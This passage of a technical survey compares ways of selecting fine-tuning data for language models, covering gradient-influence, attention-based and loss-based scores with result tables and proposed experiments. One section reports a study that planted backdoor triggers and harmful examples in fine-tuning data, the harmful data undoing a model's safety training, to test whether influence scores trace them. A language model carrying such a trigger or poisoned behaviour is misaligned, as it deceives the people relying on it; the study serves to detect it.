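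Zhang and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro accuracy depended mainly on answer format when the prompt contained no examples, because many fine-tuned models failed to give answers in the expected form. Nayak and colleagues had used this kind of prompt when they found a clear lead for LESS on MMLU-Pro with Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues retrained the models on the same selections and put five worked examples in the prompt. With 10,000 training examples, LESS then scored 21.0, and both RDS+ and random selection scored 20.7. Much of the original lead may have come from models learning how to present an answer.

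The query set is also small, and it is used both to rank the pool and to measure the loss. Eight queries represent 1,319 test questions for GSM8K, and nine represent 5,077 for TyDiQA. A subset that suits those queries will lower the query loss even if it helps little with the rest of the test.

Newer models may have little accuracy left to gain from fine-tuning. Qwen3 4B did better on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning than after, whichever examples Nayak and colleagues selected. They suggest that the pool lacked useful examples or that test questions had leaked into pretraining. If all ten bands give nearly the same accuracy, their order is mostly noise, and the correlation will be weak even for a good score.

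At larger budgets, low query loss also did not guarantee higher accuracy. LESS had the lowest query loss on all five tasks at every budget from 500 to 10,000 examples. But on Codex, its accuracy with Llama-2-7B was below that of random selection at 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples (25.0, 24.5 and 26.6, against 26.4, 27.3 and 30.6). The Codex test has only 148 problems, so each difference is weak evidence on its own.

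### Different examples, similar gradients

LESSER and LESS give similar accuracy on average, even though they select mostly different examples. When each selected 5,000 of 197,196 examples for Llama-2-7B, an average of about 350 were the same, compared with about 127 expected from two random selections. Across all four models, the overlap ranged from 143 to 1,004 examples.

Part of the disagreement comes from using only one layer. Zhang and colleagues ranked candidates by the output-layer gradient and by the full gradient, both computed on the pretrained model, and found a median rank correlation of 0.52. Adding the gradients of half the model's other layers, starting from the last, raised the correlation only to 0.65. But the two signals tend to favor the same kind of example: in 19 of 20 pairs, candidates in the top 10% by output-layer gradient also scored above average on the gradients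 from the rest of the network.

Training averages the gradients of a whole batch, so Zhang and colleagues compared batches as well as examples. Plain cosine similarity is misleading for batches because most of them push the model in a common direction, whatever the selection method. Even pairs of random batches had a median cosine of 0.81. Batch gradients of (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, would have a cosine of 0.98, although the parts that distinguish them point in opposite directions.

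The researchers therefore subtracted the average gradient of a random batch, $\mu$, before comparing:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(G_S - \mu)^\top (G_{S'} - \mu)\right]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert G_S - \mu\rVert^2\ \mathbb{E}\lVert G_{S'} - \mu\rVert^2}}$$

Here $G_S$ and $G_{S'}$ are the full-model gradients of batches from two selections. With 128 examples per batch, the median alignment with LESS was 0.29 for LESSER, 0.03 for RDS+ and about zero for random selection. Two separate batches from the same LESS selection had an alignment of only 0.53, so LESSER's 0.29 is more than half of the practical maximum.

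Different examples can produce similar batches because a batch averages their gradients. Suppose every example's gradient, after subtracting $\mu$, consists of a shared part of length 1 and independent noise of length 10. Two examples then have an expected alignment of about 0.01. In a batch of 128, averaging shrinks the noise to a length of 0.88 and leaves the shared part unchanged, so the expected alignment between two batches rises to 0.56.

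With LESSER and LESS, most of the reduction in query loss also comes early. In runs of 80 updates, LESSER had achieved a median of 84% of its largest reduction by the tenth update, LESS 82% and random selection 35%. A score computed before training can therefore work well, because most of its effect occurs while the model is still close to its starting point. This also favors the score in the banded test, where training on 500 examples for two epochs takes only about eight updates. The test is weaker evidence about longer runs, in which randomly chosen examples have more time to catch up.

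However, a method doesn't need to align with LESS to reach good accuracy. Averaged over the 20 model-task pairs at a budget of 5,000, RDS+ scored 54.3 and LESS 54.1, although their batches had almost no gradient alignment with each other. Gradient alignment therefore doesn't explain why RDS+ does as well as LESS, though it can explain why LESSER behaves like LESS.

### Can influence estimates find the responsible examples?

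More critical studies test influence estimates on cases where the responsible training data is known. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B chat models with LoRA, then tried to trace the models' outputs back to the right training examples.

They compared four scores: the plain inner product of gradients, two that approximate the inverse Hessian (LiSSA and DataInf), and one that compares hidden states. They tested how well each score found three kinds of training examples: harmful ones mixed with harmless ones, ones of the same class as a test example, and ones containing the phrase that triggered a planted backdoor. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked training example was of the right kind for Llama-2-7B.

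| Test | Plain gradients | LiSSA | DataInf | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion of a sentence, 5 classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammatical changes, 10 classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems, 10 classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor with 1 trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
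| Backdoors with 5 triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

These are poor results for influence estimates. When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, plain gradients were right 0.1% of the time, compared with 8% for a random guess. The harmful examples did cause the behavior. Training on the mixture raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0.24% to 90.48%, while training on harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%.

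Results this far below chance suggest a systematic bias. Plain gradients and both Hessian methods use inner products, so a few harmless examples with very long gradients could rank first for almost every query. LESS avoids this by using cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against unnormalized influence scores than against LESS.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) also found that gradient length is a poor guide to which examples to keep, in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on half of each batch of 128 examples. Keeping the examples with the longest gradients gave an average score of 52.7 over four tasks, compared with 52.6 for a random half and 54.2 for the whole batch.

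The class tests define a correct answer in a way that favors hidden states. Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples belong to the same class as the test example, but an example from another class might change the model's answer more. To check their assumption, they trained on the examples that each score selected. Hidden states selected better training sets for the emotion and grammar data, while all the scores did about equally well on the arithmetic data. This supports using hidden states to find similar examples in small, cleanly divided datasets, although RDS+ hardly predicted query loss in a large mixed pool.

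Hidden states had a smaller advantage when the task was to find all the harmful examples. With the Mistral model and 8% harmful data, the example ranked highest using hidden states was harmful 96.0% of the time, but the top 20 contained only 16.1% of the harmful examples, compared with 10.7% for plain gradients.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures partly to inaccurate Hessian estimates and uncertain convergence. They also argue that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behavior. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning both moved the parameters by a distance of about 0.13, but only the harmful data undid the model's safety training. This is a weak argument against influence scores, which depend on the direction of the movement as well as the distance.

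*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* had reported more favorable results a year earlier. For models with up to 52 billion parameters, its estimates were competitive with iterative methods that need much more computation. But that comparison measured how accurately a method computes the influence formula, whereas Li and colleagues tested whether the result identifies the right data, which even an accurate calculation could fail to do.

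The banded tests partly answer these criticisms, because training on the ranked data showed that normalized gradients do predict query loss. The tests don't show what the gradients measure in that data.

### Task content or answer format?

Xia and colleagues argued that LESS finds examples that require the same reasoning as the queries. This is hard to verify in ordinary datasets because task and format are correlated; knowledge tests, for example, are often multiple-choice. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) separated task from format by rewriting the same questions with different kinds of answer.

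The researchers took five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading, arithmetic, science and code, and wrote each in seven formats, making 35 datasets. Two formats asked for a binary judgment (such as "True" or "False"), four asked for one of four labeled options, and one asked for an answer in JSON, a structured text format. For 64 examples from each dataset, the researchers computed gradients of the answer tokens. They left out the input and output vocabulary matrices so that shared answer words could not directly make the gradients similar.

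Examples within a dataset also differ from one another, which lowers the average cosine between datasets. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the typical similarity within each dataset:

$$\tilde c(A, B) = \frac{\hat c(A, B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

where $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average cosine between examples of datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the averages within each. If the average between datasets is 0.08 and the averages within them are 0.25 and 0.16, the corrected similarity is 0.08/0.2, or 0.4.

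Datasets from different benchmarks with the same answer type had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. Datasets from the same benchmark with different answer types had a similarity of about zero, no higher than datasets that shared neither benchmark nor answer type. This pattern held for eight models from four families, and from early pretraining through instruction tuning.

These results strongly suggest that gradients reflect answer format more than subject matter when answers are short. They are weaker evidence about long responses. If the answer to an arithmetic question is just "B", it contains no written reasoning, so its gradient is unlikely to resemble that of a worked solution. Kim and colleagues note that they tested only English question answering.

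They also analyzed the examples that LESS had selected in the original experiments. Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the pool, chain-of-thought answers 2.4 times as common for BBH, and short answers 1.9 times as common for TyDiQA. Letter answers still made up only about 3% of the MMLU selection, because they were just 0.9% of the pool. Ratios for such a rare format are also uncertain, because the rules used to label formats matched human labels on only 27 of 30 examples.

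Training on the right format often improves benchmark scores, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so selecting for format isn't necessarily a mistake. Their results challenge only the explanation for LESS's gains. Format could also help explain the gap between loss and accuracy. A model may learn the form of the expected answer within a few updates, which would quickly lower the query loss without improving the model's reasoning. To test this, researchers could give every response in the pool the same format and see whether gradient selection still helps.

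A related problem is that small changes in wording or formatting can greatly change an example's score. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* proposes a method called CIGA to address this. CIGA uses gradients only from layers where they stay stable under such changes, and combines them with a representation of the input's meaning. The paper reports more stable rankings and better average performance.

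### The missing comparison for attention

Neither Nayak and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included an attention-based score in their banded tests. The main experiments with TRIM, Data Whisperer and AIR compare each method's top-scoring examples with other selections, so they can't show whether usefulness declines steadily down the ranking.

The weak correlation for RDS+ may not hold for TRIM, even though both compare hidden states. RDS+ used the pretrained model, while TRIM depends heavily on its warmup. Hidden states may predict query loss much better once the model has trained on part of the pool.

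TRIM would be easy to test because it already gives each candidate a single score. Researchers could rank the pool, train on 500 examples from each score band, and then repeat this with equal weights on all query tokens. If the correlation between score and accuracy stayed the same, the hidden states would account for it and the attention weights would add little. For AIR, researchers would also have to match the bands for length and repetition.

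## Attention-based and influence-based selection in direct comparisons

Few experiments test an attention-based score and a gradient-based score under the same protocol. Nagaraj and colleagues' comparison of TRIM with LESS is the most informative, because both methods select data for a target task. Wang and colleagues compared Data Whisperer with GraNd, which measures only gradient size and so doesn't represent influence scores.

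### TRIM and LESS on the same pool

Nagaraj and colleagues used the four instruction collections from the original LESS experiments, which total 270,679 examples. FLAN v2 (a mixture of language tasks) and a collection of chain-of-thought answers supplied 100,000 examples each. The rest came from OASST1 (multi-turn conversations) and Dolly (everyday instructions).

Each method selected a share of this pool, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each share with the same settings. The table gives accuracy averaged over three seeds. The average across benchmarks covers only the first three, and a dash means Nagaraj and colleagues report no result.

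| Training data | MMLU, 5% | BBH, 5% | TyDiQA, 5% | Average | GSM8K, 1% | GSM8K, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 45.60 | 38.30 | 46.40 | 43.43 | 14.00 | 14.00 |
| Random | 45.84 | 37.13 | 52.45 | 45.14 | 15.43 | 18.21 |
| RDS | 45.27 | 35.13 | 46.10 | 42.17 | – | – |
| BM25 | 46.12 | 37.40 | 52.70 | 45.41 | – | – |
| S2L | 46.70 | 37.24 | 52.74 | 45.56 | 16.48 | 18.55 |
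| TAGCOS | 48.12 | 38.24 | 53.45 | 46.60 | 17.23 | 18.72 |
| LESS | 49.23 | 39.45 | 56.13 | 48.27 | 17.34 | 20.72 |
| TRIM | 49.33 | 39.73 | 56.62 | 48.56 | 22.33 | 29.52 |
| Full pool | 50.12 | 42.84 | 54.00 | 48.99 | 30.25 | 30.25 |

On the first three benchmarks, TRIM and LESS are practically tied. TRIM leads by 0.29 points on average, and the reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.2 for that difference. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the three seeds may capture differences in the selected data but little of the randomness in fine-tuning. BM25 always selects the same examples, so its results can vary only because of training, yet its standard deviation is 0.0 on all three benchmarks.

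The comparison seems fair to LESS, which beat random selection by 3.1 points on average, close to the 3.3 points that Xia and colleagues originally reported for the same model and benchmarks.

In an earlier set of experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 model, TRIM averaged 45.4 on three tests of common sense, compared with 44.2 for LESS and 42.0 for random selection. TRIM led LESS by about 1.7 points on both CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA but by only 0.1 on HellaSwag.

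### The large gap on GSM8K

TRIM's advantage over LESS is much larger on GSM8K, at 5.0 points with 1% of the pool and 8.8 points with 5%. The paper's abstract claims that TRIM beats other methods by up to 9%, a figure that comes from this task alone. With 5% of the pool, TRIM achieved 94% of the improvement that the full pool gives over random selection, while LESS achieved 21%.

TRIM's selected examples are longer, but the amount of text can't explain all of its advantage over LESS. TRIM with 1% of the pool beat LESS with 5% (22.33 against 20.72). The 2,700 examples in TRIM's 1% selection would have to average about 1,600 tokens, more than three times the average in its 5% selection, to match the total text in the LESS selection. Longer examples could still help by teaching the model to write out more steps.

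Step-by-step format is a more plausible cause. The pool contains 100,000 chain-of-thought examples, and Nagaraj and colleagues found that TRIM selected more heavily from reasoning-heavy sources when the target was BBH or GSM8K. TRIM also kept most of its gain when the query answers no longer matched their questions, which suggests that it selects for the vocabulary and style of worked solutions.

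But LESS can select this format too, since its original selection for BBH also favored chain-of-thought answers. Nagaraj and colleagues found no simple relationship between the share of any one source and accuracy.

Training a model on a random sample with the same mix of sources and lengths as TRIM's selection would help settle the question. A score around 28 would mean that TRIM succeeded mostly by choosing the right collection, while a score around 20 would mean that the choice of individual examples matters.

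The chain-of-thought source might also contain problems from GSM8K's training set, a possibility the paper doesn't address. A method that selected them would have a large advantage that might not carry over to other tasks. It would be easy to count these problems in each method's selection.

Part of the gap may reflect a weakness of LESS on arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues reproduce results from Nayak and colleagues in which Llama-2-7B was trained on 10,000 examples from Tulu V2. The model scored 22.6 on GSM8K with examples selected by LESS, 24.2 with RDS+, which uses hidden states, and 17.3 with random selection. LESS gained more over random selection there than in the TRIM experiment, but still scored below RDS+.

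In experiments by Heo and colleagues, LESS did worse than random selection on GSM8K, while their interaction-aware influence method did better. Gradients can therefore identify useful arithmetic data, and LESS may not be the strongest influence-based method for this task. Both methods used a single warmup checkpoint instead of the four that LESS normally uses, which may have hurt LESS. Nobody has compared TRIM with the interaction-aware method.

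The advantage also seems specific to arithmetic in a mixed pool. Nagaraj and colleagues tested the models trained on the GSM8K selections on other tasks. TRIM scored 46.1 on MMLU and 39.6 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while LESS scored 46.3 and 39.9. With an all-mathematics pool, the two methods were almost equal on GSM8K.

### Transfer to other models

TRIM's selections also worked for models other than the one that scored them. Nagaraj and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to select 5% of the pool, then trained Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on that data. For comparison, they also used TRIM with each of these two models to select its own training data.

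This test did not include LESS, so the last column gives the results that Xia and colleagues reported when each model selected its own data with LESS. Those results come from separate training runs, so small differences mean little.

| Trained model | Benchmark | Random | TRIM, selected by Llama-2-7B | TRIM, selected by the same model | LESS, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 53.16 | 54.50 | 54.10 | 54.0 |
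| | BBH | 46.48 | 49.83 | 50.02 | 50.6 |
| | TyDiQA | 51.81 | 56.70 | 54.12 | 54.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.10 | 60.40 | 61.72 | 61.8 |
| | BBH | 53.12 | 55.50 | 56.12 | 56.0 |
| | TyDiQA | 55.18 | 60.43 | 59.83 | 60.3 |

The transferred data beat random selection in all six cases, though by only 0.3 points for Mistral-7B on MMLU. For Llama-2-13B, it gave a higher average than the model's own selection (53.7 against 52.7), mostly because of TyDiQA. For Mistral-7B, it was slightly worse (58.8 against 59.2).

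When each model selects its own data, TRIM's averages are within 0.4 points of the original LESS results for both models, so the near tie on Llama-2-7B seems to extend to them.

Selecting data with a smaller model worked as well as selecting it with the model being trained. Nagaraj and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B to select data for Llama-3.1-8B, which is about eight times as large, and for a Mistral model of similar size to the 8B model. On the three tests of common sense, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.2 and the Mistral model 65.4 with this data, compared with 63.5 and 64.8 when the larger models were used to select the data, and 62.6 and 63.2 with random selection.

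The small model's selection scored higher in all six comparisons. Many of the gaps are within noise, but a developer apparently loses little by scoring data with a much smaller model. The result doesn't show that attention-based selection is better than gradient-based selection, because this test also had no LESS baseline.

### Data Whisperer and the size of gradients

Wang and colleagues tested Data Whisperer against GraNd and EL2N on GSM8K, DialogSum and BioInstruct. They selected 1%, 5% and 10% of each dataset and fine-tuned three models with LoRA. They measured accuracy on GSM8K and ROUGE-L on the other two. The table gives averages over the three selection sizes, calculated from their results.

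| Model | Dataset | Random | EL2N | GraNd | Data Whisperer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 63.8 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 68.2 |
| | DialogSum | 37.7 | 32.3 | 36.1 | 40.4 |
| | BioInstruct | 33.9 | 32.1 | 34.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 60.3 | 60.7 | 62.6 | 64.2 |
| | DialogSum | 34.7 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 39.0 |
| | BioInstruct | 35.2 | 34.6 | 32.6 | 37.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | GSM8K | 50.4 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
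| | DialogSum | 32.6 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 35.5 |
| | BioInstruct | 25.0 | 23.8 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| All | All | 41.5 | 40.8 | 41.7 | 45.4 |

Data Whisperer beat GraNd and EL2N in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and budget, by an average of 3.7 points over GraNd and 4.5 over EL2N. GraNd barely improved on random selection, and EL2N did slightly worse than random.

This is good evidence against selecting the examples with the longest gradients, but it doesn't bear much on influence-based selection. GraNd scores examples by gradient length, which LESS discards, and doesn't measure whether an update would help with the target task.

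One other baseline, STAFF, also uses gradient size. It uses a smaller model's gradients to estimate how much effort an example requires, then checks those estimates on the model to be trained. It doesn't compare candidates with target examples either. On the two models for which Wang and colleagues report it, STAFF averaged 40.8, GraNd 40.0 and Data Whisperer 43.9.

Attention also explains only part of Data Whisperer's lead. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the complete method beat GraNd by 3.3 points on average, while a version that used only the answer score, with no attention weights, still beat GraNd by 2.0.

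The GSM8K results at the smallest budget are hard to interpret. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 21.2 before fine-tuning and between 21 and 25 after training on 1% of the data, whichever method selected it. With 5%, even random selection raised its score to 79.3. A model is unlikely to learn that much arithmetic from a few hundred examples, so much of the gain probably comes from learning to give answers in the expected form. The P2D experiments by Chen and colleagues also suggest this, since the same model scored 62.3 in their setup before any fine-tuning.

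### Missing comparisons

AIR has not been compared directly with an influence method. Liu and colleagues mention influence-based scoring as an existing approach, but they tested AIR only against simpler rules, such as random selection, and against the curated s1K set.

The P2D experiments have the same gap. Their selection baselines are IFD, Nuggets and Data Whisperer, none of which estimates influence on a target.

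Studies of gradient methods, in turn, leave out attention-based methods. Zhang and colleagues compared LESSER with LESS, RDS+ and random selection but not with TRIM, although LESSER and TRIM require similar amounts of compute.

Nagaraj and colleagues presented TRIM at ICML 2026, but as of December 2026 no other team appears to have published a comparison of TRIM or AIR with an influence method. Nearly all the evidence on how these methods rank against competing ones comes from the people who proposed them.

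### How fair the baselines are

Researchers usually know how to get good results from a method they propose, and may spend less effort on the alternatives. Data Whisperer shows how much this could matter, because both its inventors and a rival team have tested it on the same datasets and two of the same models.

In the original experiments by Wang and colleagues, models trained on the 10% of the data that Data Whisperer selected scored 0.7 points lower than models trained on the full dataset, averaged over the six combinations of dataset and model. When Chen and colleagues ran Data Whisperer as a baseline for P2D, the average shortfall was 6.4 points. Both teams used LoRA for these results.

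The difference was largest on BioInstruct. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the original experiment gave 39.2 for the selected data and 40.2 for the full dataset, while the later one gave 28.1 for the selected data and 38.1 for the full dataset. Prompts, training settings and the choice of attention layer could all contribute, so this doesn't show that either team made a mistake. But a discrepancy of almost six points is larger than most differences between selection methods.

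A more specific problem with TRIM's comparison is its choice of hidden-state baseline, RDS. RDS represents each example by the hidden state of its last token and compares that state with the average for the target examples. It scored 42.2 on average, three points below random selection and even below the pretrained model.

RDS+, which averages hidden states over the whole example, did about as well as LESS in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. TRIM also compares hidden states, so RDS+ is the most natural baseline for it, and beating RDS doesn't show that TRIM would beat RDS+. The GSM8K test, where TRIM has its largest lead, includes no hidden-state baselines.

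The main TRIM experiments also use Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that scored 14% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, so better data had plenty of room to raise its score. Current models start much higher, and Nayak and colleagues found that the ranking of selection methods could change with newer models and data pools. The tests with Llama 3 models partly address this concern, but they cover only common-sense questions.

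Even a fair comparison of TRIM and LESS would not isolate the effect of using attention rather than gradients, because the methods differ in many other ways. TRIM compares individual tokens by their hidden states, while LESS compares whole responses by their gradients. TRIM also scores with only the last warmup checkpoint, while LESS combines four.

LESS and TRIM also treat the queries differently. LESS averages the query gradients within a subtask, so all ten GSM8K queries probably become one vector. TRIM keeps a separate fingerprint for every distinct token and raises the score for a single excellent match. Any of these choices could explain the gap on GSM8K, with or without attention weights.

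### An experiment that would isolate attention

A cleaner experiment would change one component of TRIM at a time. Every version would use the same pool, queries, warmup checkpoint and selection rule. TRIM can score prompts, responses or both, so the experiment would fix that choice in advance for all versions. The budget would be set in tokens, which would remove the advantage of selecting longer examples.

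| Version | Representation of the queries | Weight of each query token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-example matching | One average hidden state per query | Equal |
| Token matching | One fingerprint per distinct token | Equal |
| TRIM | One fingerprint per distinct token | Attention saliency |
| Shuffled TRIM | One fingerprint per distinct token | The same saliency values, randomly reassigned |
| Gradient-weighted TRIM | One fingerprint per distinct token | Length of the token's output-layer gradient |

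Comparing whole-example matching with token matching would show how much TRIM gains from working with tokens, and comparing token matching with TRIM would show what attention adds. If shuffled TRIM did as well as TRIM, where the model attends would not matter, and uneven weights alone would explain any gain.

The most direct comparison of the two signals would be between TRIM and a gradient-weighted version of it. The two versions would differ only in whether they use attention or gradients, and they would need nearly the same compute, since a forward pass is enough to compute output-layer gradients. Adding LESSER, run on the warmup checkpoint, would show how both versions compare with a complete influence score.

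The query set should be larger than usual. Saliency affects only tokens that occur more than once in the queries, so attention can help little with only ten examples. With 100 queries, many more tokens would repeat.

The number of training runs matters too. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, as TRIM's did on MMLU, it would take almost 30 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points. Detecting a one-point difference would take only a handful. Three seeds are therefore enough to confirm a gap as large as the one on GSM8K, but far too few to tell whether TRIM or LESS is better on the other three benchmarks.

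## When internal scores beat loss-based scores and random selection

An internal score is worth computing only if it chooses better data than a loss-based score or a random draw, which usually need less compute. Internal scores have the clearest advantage when a developer selects a small subset for one task from a mixed pool. This advantage shrinks or disappears when the pool already suits the task, when the subset is large, or when the base model has little left to learn.

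### How well the pool matches the task

Nagaraj and colleagues tested S2L, the loss-curve method, on GSM8K with two data pools. When they selected 5% of their general pool for Llama-2-7B, S2L barely beat random selection and scored well below TRIM. The other pool was MathInstruct, which contains math problems from 13 sources, and each method selected half of it.

| Training data | GSM8K | SVAMP |
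|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 3.10 | 12.40 |
| Random half | 48.16 | 63.30 |
| TAGCOS half | 50.20 | 64.15 |
| LESS half | 52.10 | 65.45 |
| TRIM half | 52.23 | 65.12 |
| S2L half | 52.45 | 65.30 |
| All of MathInstruct | 51.15 | 66.12 |

When selecting from MathInstruct, S2L beats random selection by 4.3 points on GSM8K. S2L, TRIM and LESS are within 0.4 points of one another on both GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. All three beat training on the full pool on GSM8K, but none does on SVAMP.

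S2L has no information about the target task, so in a mixed pool much of what it selects has nothing to do with arithmetic. In a mathematics pool nearly every example is relevant, so the selection mainly needs to cover different kinds of problem, which S2L does. TRIM and LESS also lost their usual advantage, because their query set was a sample of 260 examples from MathInstruct itself and represented the pool instead of a separate target. The budget also rose from 5% to 50%, so the pool may not explain the whole change.

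Giving a loss-based method a query set does not always help. CLD, an earlier method from the same team, compares how a candidate's loss and the query loss change during training. On the general pool, it averaged 42.6 over MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, 2.5 points below random selection. Losses tend to fall together early in training whatever the examples contain, so similar curves may be weak evidence of shared content.

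Perplexity also did fairly well on specialized data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn More, Forget Less*, selected half of three question-answering datasets in medicine, law and finance, and fine-tuned three models on each. They also proposed a method called GrADS, which adds up the gradient sizes at the model's first and last layers and keeps the examples whose totals are most common. Averaged over the nine combinations, the ROUGE-L scores were:

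| Training data | Average ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random half | 21.8 |
| Full dataset | 22.1 |
| Perplexity half | 22.8 |
| LESS half | 23.1 |
| GrADS half | 23.2 |

Selecting by perplexity achieved about three quarters of LESS's gain over random selection. LESS did better in 19 of the 27 comparisons across three measures of text overlap, so its small lead is fairly consistent. But overlap with a reference answer can reflect the right style as well as the right content. GrADS also requires training on the full dataset for an epoch before it can select anything, which uses much of the compute that selection could save.

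Despite these results, perplexity does not dependably predict fine-tuning gains. It can help rank examples within one domain, but it doesn't distinguish a hard legal question from a hard chemistry question when only one is useful.

### Selecting without a query set

When a developer wants a generally better assistant and has no target task, influence on a query set is not available. The closest comparison between a gradient score and a loss-based score in this setting comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. Its method uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trains five separate LoRA adapters on the whole pool for two epochs. The score is

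$$u(z) = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_1 + \epsilon} \cdot \frac{1}{V_2 + \epsilon}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the example's average gradient norms across the adapters in the first and second epochs, $V_2$ is the variance of the norms across adapters in the second epoch, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose an example's gradient norm falls from 4 to 1. If the variance is 0.5, the score is about 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. If the adapters disagree more and the variance is 3, it is only 0.25. The method therefore favors examples that the model learns quickly and that affect all the adapters similarly.

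The loss-based method in the comparison was Superfiltering, which ranks examples by IFD computed with GPT-2. Both methods selected 5%, 10% or 15% of each of two versions of Alpaca, one with answers from GPT-4. For 298 prompts, two language models then compared the answers of Llama-2 models trained on each subset with those of a model trained on the full dataset. A score of 1 means as many wins as losses, and each additional 0.01 means about three more net wins.

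The paper reports that the gradient method matched or beat both Superfiltering and random selection in 19 of 24 settings, but most of its leads over Superfiltering were small. With all parameters trained and budgets of 10% or 15%, it led Superfiltering in seven of eight settings, five of them by 0.02 or less. It lost the other by 0.14, so its average lead across the eight was about 0.01. Both methods clearly beat random selection, which scored between 0.93 and 0.99 in these settings.

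Human judges preferred the gradient-selected model to the full-data model by 44 wins to 37 on one dataset and 49 to 43 on the other. With 100 prompts each, gaps that small could easily be chance, and the human test did not include Superfiltering. Superfiltering's IFD score needs only two forward passes per example, while the gradient method requires training five adapters first, so Superfiltering is more practical unless later tests show a larger difference.

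### Estimating influence from losses alone

Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari (2026), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, show that losses can carry much of the information in an influence score. Their method relies on a symmetry in the one-step estimate. A step on candidate $z$ lowers the loss on query $q$ by about the same amount as a step on $q$ lowers the loss on $z$:

$$\ell(\theta; q) - \ell(\theta - \eta g_z; q) \;\approx\; \eta\, g_q^\top g_z \;\approx\; \ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta - \eta g_q; z)$$

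The symmetry lets the developer train briefly on the query set instead of on each candidate, then score each candidate by how much its loss falls. If one candidate's loss falls from 1.50 to 1.42 and another's rises from 2.00 to 2.01, their scores are 0.08 and −0.01, so the first is the better choice.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 4,096 random examples for four epochs. After each epoch, they trained the model on the queries at a tenth of the learning rate and scored each remaining example in the pool by its change in loss. They tested three versions of the score, using the raw change, its absolute size, or improvements only. To limit length bias, they selected equally from ten length ranges. Half of the final training set came from the top-scoring examples and half from the random examples.

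Jain and colleagues ran five experiments, each repeated ten times, with different combinations of three instruction datasets. With 8,192 training examples, their method got a lower test loss than LESS in four experiments and a slightly higher one in the fifth. It took 2 hours and 3 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 5 minutes for LESS. Selecting the examples the model was most uncertain about, without using the queries, did not match these gains.

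The comparison favors the new method in two ways. LESS selected only its top scorers, without the length ranges or the random half, so some of the difference may come from the selection rule. The query set also had 1,024 examples, far more than most developers have for a new task. The instruction-tuning results measure test loss, which was an unreliable guide to accuracy in earlier experiments.

The method also complicates the comparison between internal and loss-based scores. It counts as loss-based under the test used for S2L because it needs only the model's output probabilities before and after training on the queries, but it estimates the same quantity as a gradient influence score. Its success, and the failure of perplexity in mixed pools, suggest that measuring how candidates and queries affect each other matters more than computing a gradient.

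### Combining loss and attention

AIR's step-weighting experiment suggested that entropy can provide much of the benefit of an internal signal. *ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a fuller test by using loss alone, attention alone, and both together. Its method selects tokens instead of examples, keeping every example but training on only some of its response tokens, usually 60%.

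The loss term measures how much the model has already improved on a token since fine-tuning began. If the pretrained model gives the token a loss of 2.0 and the current model gives it 1.2, the improvement is 0.8. Qin and colleagues rescale these values to run from 0 to 1 within each response. The attention term is the share of attention that the token gives to the instruction, averaged over the heads of one late layer. The combined score is

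$$s_i = \gamma\, r_i + (1 - \gamma)\, a_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rescaled improvement, $a_i$ is the attention to the instruction, and $\gamma$ is 0.5 by default. A token with values of 0.8 and 0.3 therefore scores 0.55.

Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence on the ranking. The loss term always covers the full range from 0 to 1, but attention might vary only between 0.2 and 0.4 within a response, in which case the loss term would determine most of the choices.

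The table gives average scores over ten benchmarks after training on 50,000 examples. All three versions of the method kept 60% of the tokens for the two Llama models and 80% for the Qwen model.

| Model | All tokens | Random tokens | Loss alone | Attention alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.35 | 49.82 | 52.02 | 51.31 | 52.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.49 | 57.42 | 58.61 | 57.80 | 59.44 |
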